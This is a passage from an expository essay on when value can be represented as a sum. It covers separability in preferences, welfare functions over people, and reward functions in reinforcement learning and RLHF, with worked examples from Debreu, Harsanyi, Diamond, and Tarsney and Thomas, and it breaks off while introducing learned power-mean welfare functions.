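# When value can be added up: separability in welfare functions and learned rewards

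## What it means for value to be a sum

A *welfare function* combines the well-being of several people into one score for the whole situation. A *reward function* in machine learning scores what an AI system does, and training pushes the system towards behaviour with higher scores. Both score things with many parts, most commonly by scoring each part separately and adding the results. A function is *additively separable*, or *additive* for short, when it can be represented by a sum of scores, one for each part, with each score depending only on that part. The parts may be people, moments in a life, features of an outcome or steps in a piece of reasoning.

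Writing value as a sum assumes that each part contributes the same amount whatever the other parts are. This assumption is plausible for some parts and plainly false for others. Economists, philosophers and engineers often make it anyway, because sums are much easier to work with than the alternatives.

### Scoring a flat

*Separability*, a chapter of the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives the example of someone choosing between two flats to rent. Flat A is small and central and costs £800 a month. Flat B is larger, lies in the suburbs and costs £600. The chooser gives A +2 for location, −1 for size and −3 for rent, a total of −2. B gets −2, +3 and −1, a total of 0, so the chooser prefers B.

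A sum can give the wrong ranking if its parts overlap. If the chooser adds "short commute" and "can get up later", each worth +1 for A and −1 for B, then A rises to 0, B falls to −2 and the ranking flips, although the flats are the same as before. The short commute was already part of what made the location good, so the chooser has now counted it twice. Location and rent can still be separate parts even though central flats tend to cost more, because a person can care about £100 of rent equally in either place. A sum needs its parts to be independent in value, but they can be statistically correlated.

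A group of parts is *separable* when the ranking of its possible contents does not depend on what the other parts are like. Rent alone is separable for most people: of two flats with the same size and location, they prefer the cheaper one, whatever that size and location may be. A pair of parts can fail where each part alone would pass. Schwarz's chapter describes someone who, at £500 a month, prefers 50 square metres in the centre to 40 at the beach, and at £400 prefers the beach. This person may well want more space and a lower rent in every setting, yet has no fixed ranking of size-and-location pairs. No sum can reproduce the pattern, because the score for rent would appear on both sides of each comparison and cancel. (In the other direction, if every group of parts is separable and at least three parts matter, a sum exists, by a theorem that Gérard Debreu proved in 1960.)

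### The two-by-two test

Separability concerns rankings. There is also a simple check on the numbers themselves. Take two parts, allow each of them two values (a or a′ for one, b or b′ for the other) and hold everything else fixed. A score U is additive only if

U(a, b) − U(a′, b) = U(a, b′) − U(a′, b′).

If value is a sum, the score for b cancels on the left and the score for b′ cancels on the right, leaving the score for a minus the score for a′ on both sides. The change from a′ to a is therefore worth the same whether the other part is b or b′. The *interaction* between the two parts is the left side minus the right side, which is how much more or less a change in one part is worth because of the other. If the interaction is nonzero for any choice of a, a′, b and b′, value is not a sum.

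Here are the flat-hunter's scores for size and location, with the rent fixed and left out.

| | Central | Suburban |
|---|---|---|
| Good size | 2 + 3 = 5 | −2 + 3 = 1 |
| A little small | 2 − 1 = 1 | −2 − 1 = −3 |
| Gain from good size | 4 | 4 |

The gain is 4 in both columns, so the interaction is zero. Bergstrom's *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences* gives an example where the interaction is not zero. A commuter would rather drive to work than cycle, and the commuter's car needs 10 gallons of petrol a week. Bergstrom gives only the ranking; the scores below are one set that fits it.

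| | 10 gallons of petrol | No petrol |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 10 | 0 |
| Bicycle | 6 | 6 |
| Gain from car over bicycle | +4 | −6 |

The interaction is 10. Different scores would give a different number, but any scores that match the commuter's ranking will show a gain in one column and a loss in the other, since few people would rather sit in a stopped car than cycle. Ethics also has possible examples of such wholes, which G. E. Moore called organic unities.

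One reply is to describe the parts more finely, a move called *redescription*. If we replace "car" and "petrol" with a single part, "how I get to work", whose values are driving, cycling and sitting in a stopped car, the interaction disappears. Schwarz's rationale is that when preferences over a list of attributes are not separable, the list may have left out something the person basically cares about. But redescription always succeeds, because in the limit it turns each complete combination into a part of its own. The "sum" then has one term, and we learn nothing about value from additivity.

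### The trap of scale

Some tables fail the test only because of the scale used for the scores. Schwarz gives the example of a person who cares only about wealth and height, and whose utility is wealth multiplied by height. The table below shows the product of two quantities, x and y, that can each be 1 or 2, alongside two other scores.

| x | y | x × y | Base-2 logarithm of x × y | Smaller of x and y |
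|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The product fails the two-by-two test, because raising x from 1 to 2 adds 1 when y is 1 and 2 when y is 2. Its base-2 logarithm passes, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so raising x adds 1 in either case. Yet the two columns rank the four options identically. If the scores are used only to rank options whose outcomes are certain, either column will do, and a preference written as a product can also be written as a sum.

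Most of this freedom disappears when the scores must also rank gambles. In standard decision theory, the score of a gamble is its *expected utility*, the average of its outcomes' scores weighted by their probabilities. Only the unit and zero point of the scores then remain a matter of choice, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Compare an even chance of (2, 2) or (1, 1) with an even chance of (2, 1) or (1, 2). By the product, the first gamble is worth (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 and the second is worth 2. By the logarithm, both are worth 1. Someone who prefers the first gamble therefore cannot use the logarithm, and the interaction is a real feature of what that person wants. *2534 Lecture 2*, slides for a University of Toronto course on decision making, states that an additive score exists exactly when the person is indifferent between any two gambles that offer the same odds on each attribute taken separately.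 Both gambles above offer an even chance of 1 or 2 on x, and the same on y, so they differ only in whether the higher values occur together.

No order-preserving rescaling can turn the minimum, shown in the last column, into a sum of one score for x and one for y, even if we ignore gambles. Raising x leaves the minimum unchanged when y is 1 but increases it when y is 2. An order-preserving rescaling keeps ties as ties and improvements as improvements, so the gain from raising x would still be zero in the first case and positive in the second. In a sum, the gain would be the same in both cases.

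Statisticians face the same problem. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* examines how geneticists test whether a gene's effect depends on the environment. If a trait is additive, any non-linear change of scale will produce interactions, given enough data. But if a gene raises the trait in one environment and lowers it in another, that reversal remains on every scale. In a two-by-two table without ties, a change of scale can remove any interaction that has no reversal. This isn't true in general, though *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* treats all such interactions as removable. Bergstrom gives the counterexample x + y + xy², which for positive quantities rises with both x and y, so it has no reversals. It gives (1, 1) and (3, 0) the same score, 3, and (3, 2) and (8, 1) the same score, 17. If a change of scale could turn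 the function into a sum of separate scores for x and y, adding these two equalities and cancelling would show that (1, 2) ties with (8, 0), but the function gives them 7 and 8.

### Why people use sums

Suppose ten yes-or-no features cover everything a person cares about. There are 2^10, or 1,024, combinations, and without further assumptions each may need its own score. A sum needs only eleven numbers, one for the case where every answer is no and one for the amount each feature adds. With twenty features, there are just over a million combinations, but a sum needs only twenty-one numbers. Nobody can ask a person a million questions, and few datasets cover a million combinations, so some restriction on how the score depends on the features is almost unavoidable.

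A model can also add up scores for small, overlapping groups of features, as the *generalised additive* models described in the University of Toronto slides do. In the slides' example, a buyer scores a car's colour and body type together. A blue saloon gets 1.0 and a blue coupé 0.7, while a red saloon gets 0.8 and a red coupé 0.9. The model can therefore represent a buyer who prefers the saloon in blue but the coupé in red. Allowing an interaction between every pair of ten features takes 56 numbers, compared with eleven for a sum over single features and 1,024 for a separate score for every combination. Somebody also has to decide which features to score together.

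### What gets added up

The parts being added may be features of a flat or a car, but they may also be people or moments. In *Lessons from economics*, the philosopher John Broome describes the economist's social welfare function, W(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ), where each u is one person's utility. Economists call the function utilitarian when W is simply the total of these utilities. The parts are moments when someone scores a life by adding up the pleasure of each day, perhaps with a discount for later days.

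Possible states of the world are parts too. Carrying an umbrella has one outcome if it rains and another if it stays dry, and expected utility multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. This sum also rests on a separability condition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* explains, the statistician Leonard Savage's theory requires that a comparison of two acts ignore the states in which they have identical consequences. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, call this axiom a separability postulate. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre, Broome's book *Weighing Goods* (1991) treats times, people and states of nature as three dimensions in which goods have a location, and asks how those goods make up overall goodness.

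People do not reliably obey the condition for states. The standard counterexample, devised by the economist Maurice Allais, can be described as a lottery with a hundred tickets. Option 1 pays $1 million on every ticket. Option 2 pays nothing on one ticket, $5 million on ten and $1 million on the other 89. Options 3 and 4 match options 1 and 2, except that those 89 tickets pay nothing. Within each pair, the 89 tickets pay the same under both options, so a sum over states requires anyone who prefers option 1 to option 2 to prefer option 3 to option 4. The University of Toronto slides report that in related set-ups 65% preferred option 1 to option 2, but only 25% preferred option 3 to option 4. Regret may explain this, since drawing the losing ticket in option 2 means having passed up a certain million. A sum could fit these preferences if the outcomes were redescribed to include that regret.

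### Rewards and returns

*Reinforcement learning* trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the *reward*. Its *trajectory* is the sequence of situations and actions. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, often with a *discount factor* between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The goal is to find a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected return.

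Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a thermostat that earns +1 at each step when the room is within two degrees of its target and 0 otherwise. This reward is *Markov*, meaning that it depends only on the present step. Over 120 one-minute steps without discounting, an evening when the room is comfortable for an hour and then cold for an hour has a return of 60. So does an evening when the room switches between comfortable and cold every minute, however much the people in it would mind the difference. The scale of the return is also more than a convention. The agent maximises an expected value, so it is comparing gambles, and replacing the return with its logarithm can change which policy is best.

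For many tasks, nobody can write the reward down. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) addresses this by asking people to compare pairs of outputs. Developers fit a *reward model* to those judgments, then train the AI system to score well on it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2023)* describes an agent that still aims to maximize expected return, but with a reward function learned from data. For language models, however, Lambert explains that the reward model normally gives one number to a complete response, so there is no sum over steps unless a developer introduces one.

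### Where the assumption hides

Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2020), an American engineering college, define the return as "some specific function" of the rewards and present the sum as the simplest case. The designer, not the agent, chooses this function. In reward learning, the designer also chooses the rule that combines the scores, and training fits only the scores themselves.

In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) explicitly assume that the reward is a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. Their procedure starts from a task, such as driving a passenger, and picks out measurable quantities to add up, such as the length of the trip and its peak acceleration. (This linear form is stricter than additivity, which would allow each term to be a nonlinear function of its quantity.) Their reasons for assuming it are practical. It keeps computation feasible, it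 is easy to interpret, and their method for finding the weights makes sense only with it. To find the weights, they ask a person to choose between two hypothetical trips. Each answer rules out the weights that are inconsistent with it, and the next question splits the remaining weights down the middle.

Shi and Knox count it as a merit that the answers can never conflict, and this does help in finding weights. But it also means that no answers could show the linear form to be wrong. Suppose a passenger values speed a good deal on a smooth ride and not at all on a rough one. Whichever trip this passenger picks, some weights still fit, and the procedure ends with a weight for speed and a weight for smoothness that match every answer given. Shi and Knox leave room for non-linearity in how the quantities are defined, so a designer could add "fast and smooth" as a separate quantity, but the designer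 would have to foresee the problem without help from the answers.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2026)* makes the assumption a condition of its theorems. It proves that the reward functions it learns for separate values are acceptable substitutes for the true ones, provided that an agent's overall ranking is a linear combination of those values. When a method learns from a fixed set of comparisons, the data can at least conflict with the assumption, and a poor fit might alert someone. But this warning is easy to miss, because the standard reward model in RLHF treats people's choices as noisy signs of an underlying score, so a judgment that depends on how two parts combine can be mistaken for an annotator's error.

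## Adding up people

When the parts are people, separability becomes an ethical claim. Suppose a policy would change Ann's and Bob's lives but not affect Carol. If value is separable, Carol's well-being makes no difference to whether the policy is an improvement. Utilitarians accept this, but many people who care about equality reject it because they think it matters how well off Ann and Bob are compared with Carol.

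### From separability to a sum

Debreu's theorem, from the previous section, says that if every group is separable and at least three people matter, the ranking can be represented by a sum. Wakker (1988) gives a general version in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*. The ranking must also be complete, transitive and continuous. Continuity means that a small enough change in someone's well-being never reverses a strict preference. Wakker requires separability only for the groups that leave out a single person. Smaller groups are then separable too, because we can change the levels of the people outside them one at a time.

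The sum comes from a measuring scale built out of ties. Start with Ann, Bob and Carol all at level 0. Pick a small improvement for Ann and call the result level 1, then find improvements for Bob and for Carol that are exactly as good. (Continuity guarantees that they exist if the first improvement is small enough.) Writing the levels in the order Ann, Bob, Carol, let Ann's level 2 be the point at which (2, 0, 0) ties with (1, 1, 0), and let Bob's level 2 be the point at which (0, 2, 0) does. If we are to add these levels up, (2, 1, 0) had better tie with (1, 2, 0), since each contains three steps. Nothing so far ensures this, but Carol can supply the missing link:

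1. A first step for Bob is as good as a first step for Carol, whatever Ann has, so (1, 1, 0) ties with (1, 0, 1).
2. Therefore (2, 0, 0) also ties with (1, 0, 1).
3. Bob is at 0 on both sides. By separability we can raise him to 1 on both sides, so (2, 1, 0) ties with (1, 1, 1).
4. The same argument with Ann and Bob swapped shows that (1, 2, 0) ties with (1, 1, 1), and hence with (2, 1, 0).

Repeating this with smaller and smaller steps gives every level a score.

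With only two people, we can't use the argument that goes through Carol. Separability also requires only that a gain for Ann be a gain whatever Bob has, and the reverse. The function x + y + xy² from the previous section satisfies this condition but still cannot be turned into a sum. For two parts, Debreu therefore needed an extra condition, which Bergstrom calls double cancellation. If (a, b) is at least as good as (a′, b′), and (a′, b″) is at least as good as (a″, b), then (a, b″) must be at least as good as (a″, b′). Any sum satisfies this, because a′ and b cancel when we add the first two inequalities.

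The proof in Debreu's 1960 paper, *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, relies on a result about three families of parallel straight lines in a plane. If we plot Ann's level on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical axis, Ann's level is constant along each vertical line and Bob's along each horizontal line. A third family of curves joins points that are equally good. Value is a sum if we can stretch the two axes until those curves become parallel straight lines.

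In 1968 the economist W. M. Gorman showed that far fewer groups need checking. If two separable groups overlap without either containing the other, then their union, the people they share and the people they do not share are separable too. Suppose the pair Ann and Bob is separable, and so is the pair Bob and Carol. Because the first pair is separable, we can replace Ann's and Bob's levels with one subtotal, f(a, b), and write the value of the whole as F(f(a, b), c). Because the second pair is separable, we can also write it as G(a, g(b, c)). So we can combine the three from the left or from the right and get the same answer, as with (2 + 3) + 4 and 2 + (3 + 4). For continuous, increasing functions, the only operations that behave like this are addition and rescaled versions of it. Ten people form 1,022 groups, not counting the empty group and the group of everyone, but checking nine overlapping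 pairs is enough. Gorman's result requires strict separability. *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) constructs examples in which it fails under a looser definition.

A separable ranking may not be additive if it isn't continuous. *Leximin*, for example, ranks situations by the well-being of the worst-off person, breaks ties by the second worst-off, and so on. It is separable, but no sum of ordinary numbers represents it, because no gain to a better-off person, however large, can make up for the smallest loss to a worse-off one. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) discusses a version of leximin that becomes additive only if each person contributes a list of numbers instead of one.

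### Caring about equality

Some egalitarian rules are not separable. A simple one multiplies the worst-off person's well-being by 3, the middle person's by 2 and the best-off person's by 1, then adds the results.

| | Carol at 0 | Carol at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann 10, Bob 10 | 30 | 70 |
| Ann 6, Bob 17 | 29 | 72 |

Moving from the first row to the second takes 4 from Ann and gives Bob 7. When Carol has 0, Ann is in the middle and Bob is at or near the top, so the weighted loss is 4 × 2 = 8 and the weighted gain is 7. When Carol has 20, Ann is at the bottom and Bob is in the middle, so the loss is 4 × 3 = 12 and the gain is 7 × 2 = 14. The ranking of the two rows therefore reverses. No change of scale can undo that, so a welfare function fitted to data as a sum over people could not reproduce both columns.

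Whether this counts against the rule or against separability depends on why one thinks being badly off is bad. A critic will ask why a choice between Ann and Bob should depend on Carol's level when Carol neither gains nor loses. An egalitarian can answer that being at the bottom is part of what is wrong with Ann's position, and whether she is at the bottom depends on Carol's level.

We can turn the egalitarian rule back into a sum over people. We score each person by taking their well-being and subtracting three-eighths of the average gap between them and the members of the group (counting the gap to oneself, which is zero). The scores add up to 15 and 14.5 when Carol has 0, and to 35 and 36 when she has 20, which are exactly half the figures in the table. The penalty is an instance of a measure that Tarsney and Thomas discuss, and they note that views that subtract a penalty for inequality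 agree with rank-weighted views as long as the population is fixed. But Ann's score now depends on Bob's and Carol's well-being, so the interaction between people remains inside the terms of the sum.

*Prioritarianism* also favours the worse off but keeps real additivity. On this view, a gain matters more the lower a person's own level is, regardless of other people's levels. It applies a curve, such as a square root, to each person's well-being and adds the results. With square roots, (10, 10) scores 6.32 and (6, 17) scores 6.57, so the unequal pair ranks higher. A sharper curve, such as −1/(w + 1), where w is well-being, reverses the ranking, with scores of −0.182 and −0.198. With either curve, Carol adds the same amount to both sides, so her level cannot affect the result. Debreu's theorem allows such views because it gives each person a score but does not require that score to be the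 person's well-being.

### Harsanyi's argument

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi derived an additive welfare function without assuming separability between people. He assumed that each person's preferences over gambles follow expected utility theory, and that society's do too. He linked them with the *Pareto principle*: if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is society, and if some people prefer one and nobody prefers the other, society prefers it too. From these assumptions he proved that social value must be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

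For two people the proof is short. By the Pareto principle, society's evaluation of a gamble can depend only on Ann's expected utility, a, and Bob's, b, so we can write it as W(a, b). Set W(0, 0) to zero and compare two gambles:

- an even chance of (a, b) or (0, 0)
- an even chance of (a, 0) or (0, b)

Both gambles give Ann an expected utility of a/2 and Bob b/2. Each person is indifferent between them, so society must be too. Society's expected utility is ½W(a, b) for the first gamble and ½W(a, 0) + ½W(0, b) for the second. Therefore W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b), and the interaction is zero. Gambles between (a, 0) and (0, 0) show in the same way that W(a, 0) is proportional to a. W(a, b) is then a weight for Ann times a, plus a weight for Bob times b. If we treat the two people alike, the weights are equal.

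This is the test from the University of Toronto slides, applied to people instead of attributes. Value can be added up across people if it doesn't matter whether Ann's good luck coincides with Bob's.

Schwarz thinks we should be suspicious of Harsanyi's argument, and his blog post *Harsanyi's trick* applies the same proof to holidays. Suppose the value of a holiday depends on its remoteness and its duration, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and define the remoteness of a lottery over holidays as the average remoteness of its prizes. Then the value of a holiday is remoteness plus duration, with no interactions and no diminishing returns. This is absurd, because we could just as well have measured remoteness by the logarithm of the distance, and value cannot be linear in both. Schwarz argues that the premises look harmless one at a time but together imply that the average value of two packages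 equals the value of their average. He finds Debreu's route to additivity plausible but considers Harsanyi's a trick.

The holiday example leaves out the link between Harsanyi's utility scale and people's preferences over gambles. Nobody is indifferent between lotteries just because they have the same average distance. But Ann's utility scale is constructed so that she ranks gambles by their expected utility, and the logarithm of her utility would get her preferences wrong. So the scale is not arbitrary in the way that kilometres are. This leaves open whether it measures how well off Ann is or only how she feels about risk.

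Prioritarianism can conflict with the Pareto principle when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose Ann can have a utility of 7 for certain or an even chance of 0 or 16, and nobody else is affected. The gamble has an expected utility of 8, so she prefers it, and by the Pareto principle, society should too. But a prioritarian who takes the square root of each utility and then averages gives the gamble (0 + 4)/2 = 2 and the safe option 2.65, and so prefers the safe option. The prioritarian has to give up the Pareto principle for gambles, evaluate risk in some other way, or deny that Ann's utility is the right measure of her good.

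### Tossing a coin

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond raised the best-known objection to Harsanyi's treatment of society. Ann and Bob both want an indivisible good, such as a single dose of medicine, and have equal claims to it. We can give it to Ann or toss a coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ann | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 1, Bob 0 |
| Toss a coin | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 1 |

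The total is 1 in every cell, so both options have an expected total of 1 and the sum ranks them equally. Most people think the coin is fairer. This conflict doesn't come from the Pareto principle, which doesn't rank the options because Bob prefers the coin and Ann does not. Diamond rejects the requirement that society evaluate a gamble by averaging the values of its possible outcomes, which rules out valuing the chance that Bob was given.

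Broome replies that the table misdescribes the outcomes. If we simply hand the good to Ann, we treat Bob unfairly, and this is bad for Bob. "Ann has it after a fair toss" and "Ann has it because we gave it to her" are therefore different outcomes. If the unfairness lowers Bob's wellbeing by 0.2, the total is 0.8 when we hand Ann the good and 1 when we toss the coin. Preferring the coin toss is then consistent with Harsanyi's premises.

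This is redescription again, which can reconcile any preference with additivity. Broome guards against this by counting two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. That restriction is sensible, but it requires a prior judgment about fairness, which additivity cannot help us make. Redescription also creates a technical problem. Proofs like Harsanyi's mix outcomes freely into new gambles, which is difficult when an outcome includes its own history. For example, it is hard to make sense of a coin toss whose prize on heads is "Ann has it without any toss". Mongin and Pivato (2015), in *Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects*, ease this problem by proving a theorem that does not require every combination to be possible, although the possible alternatives must still form a connected range.

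### Dominance in place of expected utility

Mongin and Pivato also drop Harsanyi's assumption that everyone follows expected utility theory. They use a grid with a row for each person and a column for each possible state of the world. Each cell holds one person's utility in one state. They assume that the social ranking respects a ranking of each row (how the gamble looks to one person) and a ranking of each column (how society looks in one state). Ann's row and the column for rain share a cell, so they are overlapping separable groups. If every way of filling in the grid is possible, Gorman's result already makes value a sum over all the cells. When the rankings are also the same from state to state, Mongin and Pivato derive both expected utility and the weighted sum over people. In their view, this strengthens Harsanyi's argument, but it also means that nobody can accept his combination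 of personal and social viewpoints while rejecting expected utility.

*Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, 2023) starts from even weaker assumptions. Under *social statewise dominance*, one gamble is better than another if it has a better outcome in every state. Under *individual stochastic dominance*, a gamble is better if it improves somebody's odds and worsens nobody's, and two gambles are equally good if everybody's odds are the same in both. A gamble improves a person's odds if it makes them at least as likely to reach any given level of wellbeing, and more likely to reach some level. People need not follow expected utility theory, or even have complete preferences.

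The egalitarian rule with weights 3, 2 and 1 cannot satisfy both principles. Two gambles on a fair coin show this, with levels listed in the order Ann, Bob, Carol.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | (10, 10, 0) | (6, 17, 20) |
| Second gamble | (6, 17, 0) | (10, 10, 20) |

The rule scores the first gamble higher on heads (30 to 29) and on tails (72 to 70), so by statewise dominance it is better. But Ann has an even chance of 10 or 6 in both gambles, Bob has an even chance of 10 or 17, and Carol has an even chance of 0 or 20. By the individual principle, the two are equally good. We can construct such a pair of gambles whenever the ranking of Ann and Bob's levels depends on Carol's. Anyone who accepts both principles must therefore accept separability, and Gustafsson and colleagues then use Debreu's theorem to get the sum. (Their theorem for a fixed population also assumes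 continuity, and that a change in one person's level can always compensate for changes to everyone else.)

An egalitarian's most natural response is to reject the individual principle. The economist Roger Myerson compared an even chance of (1, 1) or (0, 0) with an even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 1). Each person has the same odds in both gambles, but the first guarantees equality and the second inequality. Caring about this difference isn't obviously irrational. Gustafsson and colleagues acknowledge the conflict. Their second theorem, which allows the population to vary, uses a narrower individual principle that does not by itself settle Myerson's case. It applies only to people who are certain to exist, requires any reshuffling of levels between states to be the same for all of them, and leaves everyone else untouched.

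Even this narrow principle rules out maximising expected average well-being. In one of their examples, Bob certainly exists, while Ann exists only if a fair coin lands heads, and then has well-being 1 under either option. The first option gives Bob 1 on heads and 7 on tails; the second gives him 9 on heads and 1 on tails. The second is better for Bob and no different for Ann. But the expected average is (1 + 7)/2 = 4 for the first option and only (5 + 1)/2 = 3 for the second, because Ann's 1 pulls the average down to 5 when Bob gets 9, whereas she doesn't exist when he gets 7.

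The narrow principle and statewise dominance, together with some less controversial conditions, imply that prospects should be ranked by the expected value of a sum in which each person who exists contributes φ(u) − φ(c). Here u is the person's lifetime utility, φ is an increasing function and c is a *critical level*, the utility at which an extra life makes the world neither better nor worse. Expected total utilitarianism is the simplest case, with φ(u) = u and c = 0. A concave φ gives a prioritarian view, which the theorem permits because it doesn't assume that society must accept people's own attitudes to risk. Diamond's objection still applies, because if it is equally good for Ann or Bob to have the medicine, statewise dominance alone makes tossing a coin exactly as good as giving it to one of them outright. Gustafsson and colleagues say that readers may take such a theorem either as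 an argument for the sum or as a warning about what the sum involves.

### When the population changes

Total utilitarianism adds up everyone's well-being, so any extra life above zero improves the world. For any population of excellent lives, some larger population of lives barely worth living is therefore better. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. A positive critical level avoids it, because extra lives between zero and that level then make the world worse. But it also has the unpleasant implication that for any population of miserable people, some larger population of people with lives slightly worth living is worse.

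*Average utilitarianism*, which values a population by its average well-being, has neither implication. But it is not a sum over people, and it is not separable. A new life improves the world if it is better than the existing average, and that average includes the dead. Suppose a couple expect their child to have a well-being of 6. If everyone who has ever lived averaged 5, having the child makes the world better, and if they averaged 7, it makes the world worse. About 100 billion people have lived, so whether the couple should have a child could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Yet research into ancient Egyptian lives seems plainly irrelevant to the couple's decision. Parfit and Jeff McMahan pressed this point, which is known as the Egyptology objection.

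An average utilitarian might count only people whom our actions could still affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that it is then hard to explain why we should improve that group's average while making the world as a whole worse. They also show that two people who share this view can work against each other. In their example, A first chooses between creating someone with well-being 0 who will be dead before B acts and someone with well-being −1 who will live later. B then chooses between creating three people at 5 and one person at 6.

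| A's choice | B's choice | Average as A counts it | Average as B counts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The life at 0 | One at 6 | 3 | 6 |
| The life at 0 | Three at 5 | 3.75 | 5 |
| The life at −1 | One at 6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| The life at −1 | Three at 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

If A creates the life at 0, B will ignore it and create one person at 6, which leaves A with an average of 3. So A creates the life at −1 instead. B responds by creating three people at 5, and both count the average as 3.5. Both would have preferred the life at 0 followed by three people at 5.

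### Large worlds

Tarsney and Thomas's main result is that average utilitarianism comes to behave like a sum if enough people exist whom the choice does not affect. Call these people the *background population*, and suppose that there are N of them with an average well-being of c. Adding m people whose average is w changes the overall average by

m(w − c) / (N + m).

The numerator is the sum of each new person's well-being minus c. The denominator depends on how many people each option adds, but if N is very large, it is almost the same for every option. Average utilitarianism then ranks the options as a critical-level view would, with the background average as the critical level.

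Their opening example shows how much difference this makes. Ten billion people have a well-being of 1. We can raise them all to 2, or leave them as they are and add new people at 1.5. If no one else exists, average utilitarianism always favours raising the ten billion, since no number of people at 1.5 can bring the average up to 2. But if there are a trillion new people and a background of 10¹⁷ past creatures whose well-being averaged zero, adding the trillion is about 75 times as good as improving the ten billion, measured from the background average. By the formula above, a background of about 3.4 billion at zero is enough to reverse the ranking, which is fewer than the number of people alive today.

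To estimate the size of the real background population, Tarsney and Thomas assume at least 10¹¹ wild mammals alive at any time and one death a year for every ten animals. That gives 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals since the extinction of the dinosaurs. Including all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰. If we give animals less weight than humans, in proportion to their lifespans and number of cortical neurons, the mammals still count for about 10¹³, a thousand times the number of living humans. Most of these animals died young, so their average well-being was probably close to zero and may have been slightly negative. If advanced alien civilisations make up most of the background, the average could be almost anything.

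The size of the background matters most when a choice affects the whole future. Tarsney and Thomas suppose that 10¹⁷ future people, with an average well-being of 2, will exist only if humanity avoids a catastrophe that has a 50% probability. They ask how much the present generation, ten billion people with an average well-being of 1, should sacrifice to lower that probability slightly. The figures below apply their results to a reduction of one in a billion, with an average well-being of zero in the background population.

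| View | Background population | Worthwhile sacrifice per living person |
|---|---|---|
| Average | None | 0.000000002 |
| Average | 10¹³ | 0.000004 |
| Average | 10²⁰ | 0.02 |
| Critical level 0 | Any | 0.02 |

With the largest background population, average utilitarianism recommends almost exactly the same sacrifice as the additive view. With a background of 10¹³, it recommends a far smaller sacrifice than the additive view does, because the background is still much smaller than the future population at stake. But that sacrifice is already 2,000 times what it would be with no background.

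Views that penalise inequality also converge, to prioritarian ones. The earlier rule subtracts three-eighths of each person's average gap to the group. If we add a vast population in which everyone is at 10, a person at level w loses three-eighths of the distance between w and 10. That person also slightly widens the average gap of everyone in the background, and these increases add up to another three-eighths of the distance. So each person contributes w minus three-quarters of the distance from 10, whatever Carol has. A unit of well-being counts for 1.75 below 10 and for 0.25 above it. Ann and Bob together contribute 20 at (10, 10) and 14.75 at (6, 17), and Carol's level no longer reverses the ranking.

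Some rank-weighted rules behave differently. If the weights level off at a positive number higher up the ranking, the rule approaches total utilitarianism, at least when comparing people who are no worse off than the worst-off member of the background. If each weight is a fixed fraction of the one before, the rule approaches a form of leximin. If the background has enough people at 100, for example, it ranks adding two people at 99 above adding one at 98 and one at 1,000. It can also have an implication that Tarsney and Thomas write "seems crazy to us", namely that adding a single excellent life, just below the best in the background, is so bad that no number of even better lives could make up for it.

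Convergence happens for the same reason that a smooth curve looks straight from close up. Against a vast background, everything we can do is a small change, and the effects of small changes on a smooth function very nearly add up. We can then treat a new life, or any other event, as contributing a fixed amount regardless of what else we do. That amount still depends on the background. Average utilitarianism takes its critical level from the background, and the curve in the inequality example bends at 10 only because everyone else is at 10. If the background were different, each life would have a different value, though the values would still add up. The Egyptology objection therefore still applies and is, if anything, stronger, because the couple deciding whether to have a child must now find out about prehistoric fish as well as ancient Egyptians.

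Average utilitarianism also loses some of its appeal. If the background population is large and its average welfare is zero, adding a huge number of lives barely worth living can be better than adding any given number of excellent ones. If the background average is positive, adding miserable lives can be better than adding a larger number of slightly good ones. An additive view with a single critical level has only one of these two problems. Tarsney and Thomas also imagine average utilitarians in the Milky Way and total utilitarians in the Andromeda Galaxy. The Andromedans could create an astronomical number of small, short-lived animals with bland lives and send the evidence to the Milky Way. This would bring the background average close to zero, and the Milky Way's average utilitarians would from then on make the choices that total utilitarians want.

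## Welfare functions learned from data

The previous section covered attempts to derive the form of a welfare function from principles. Some machine learning researchers instead estimate a welfare function from people's decisions. Data could in principle show whether value is separable between people, but researchers must choose a family of functions before fitting one, and the most popular family contains only separable functions.

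### Fitting a power mean

In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) try to recover a policy maker's idea of fairness from past decisions. One of their examples is the Covid-19 pandemic, when closing schools helped medically vulnerable people but arguably hurt students and parents. The learning algorithm receives each option as a list of utilities, one for each person affected. It also receives either the policy maker's numerical rating of each option or only which of two options the policy maker preferred.

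The algorithm then fits a *weighted power mean*:

M = (w₁u₁^p + w₂u₂^p + … + wₙuₙ^p)^(1/p)

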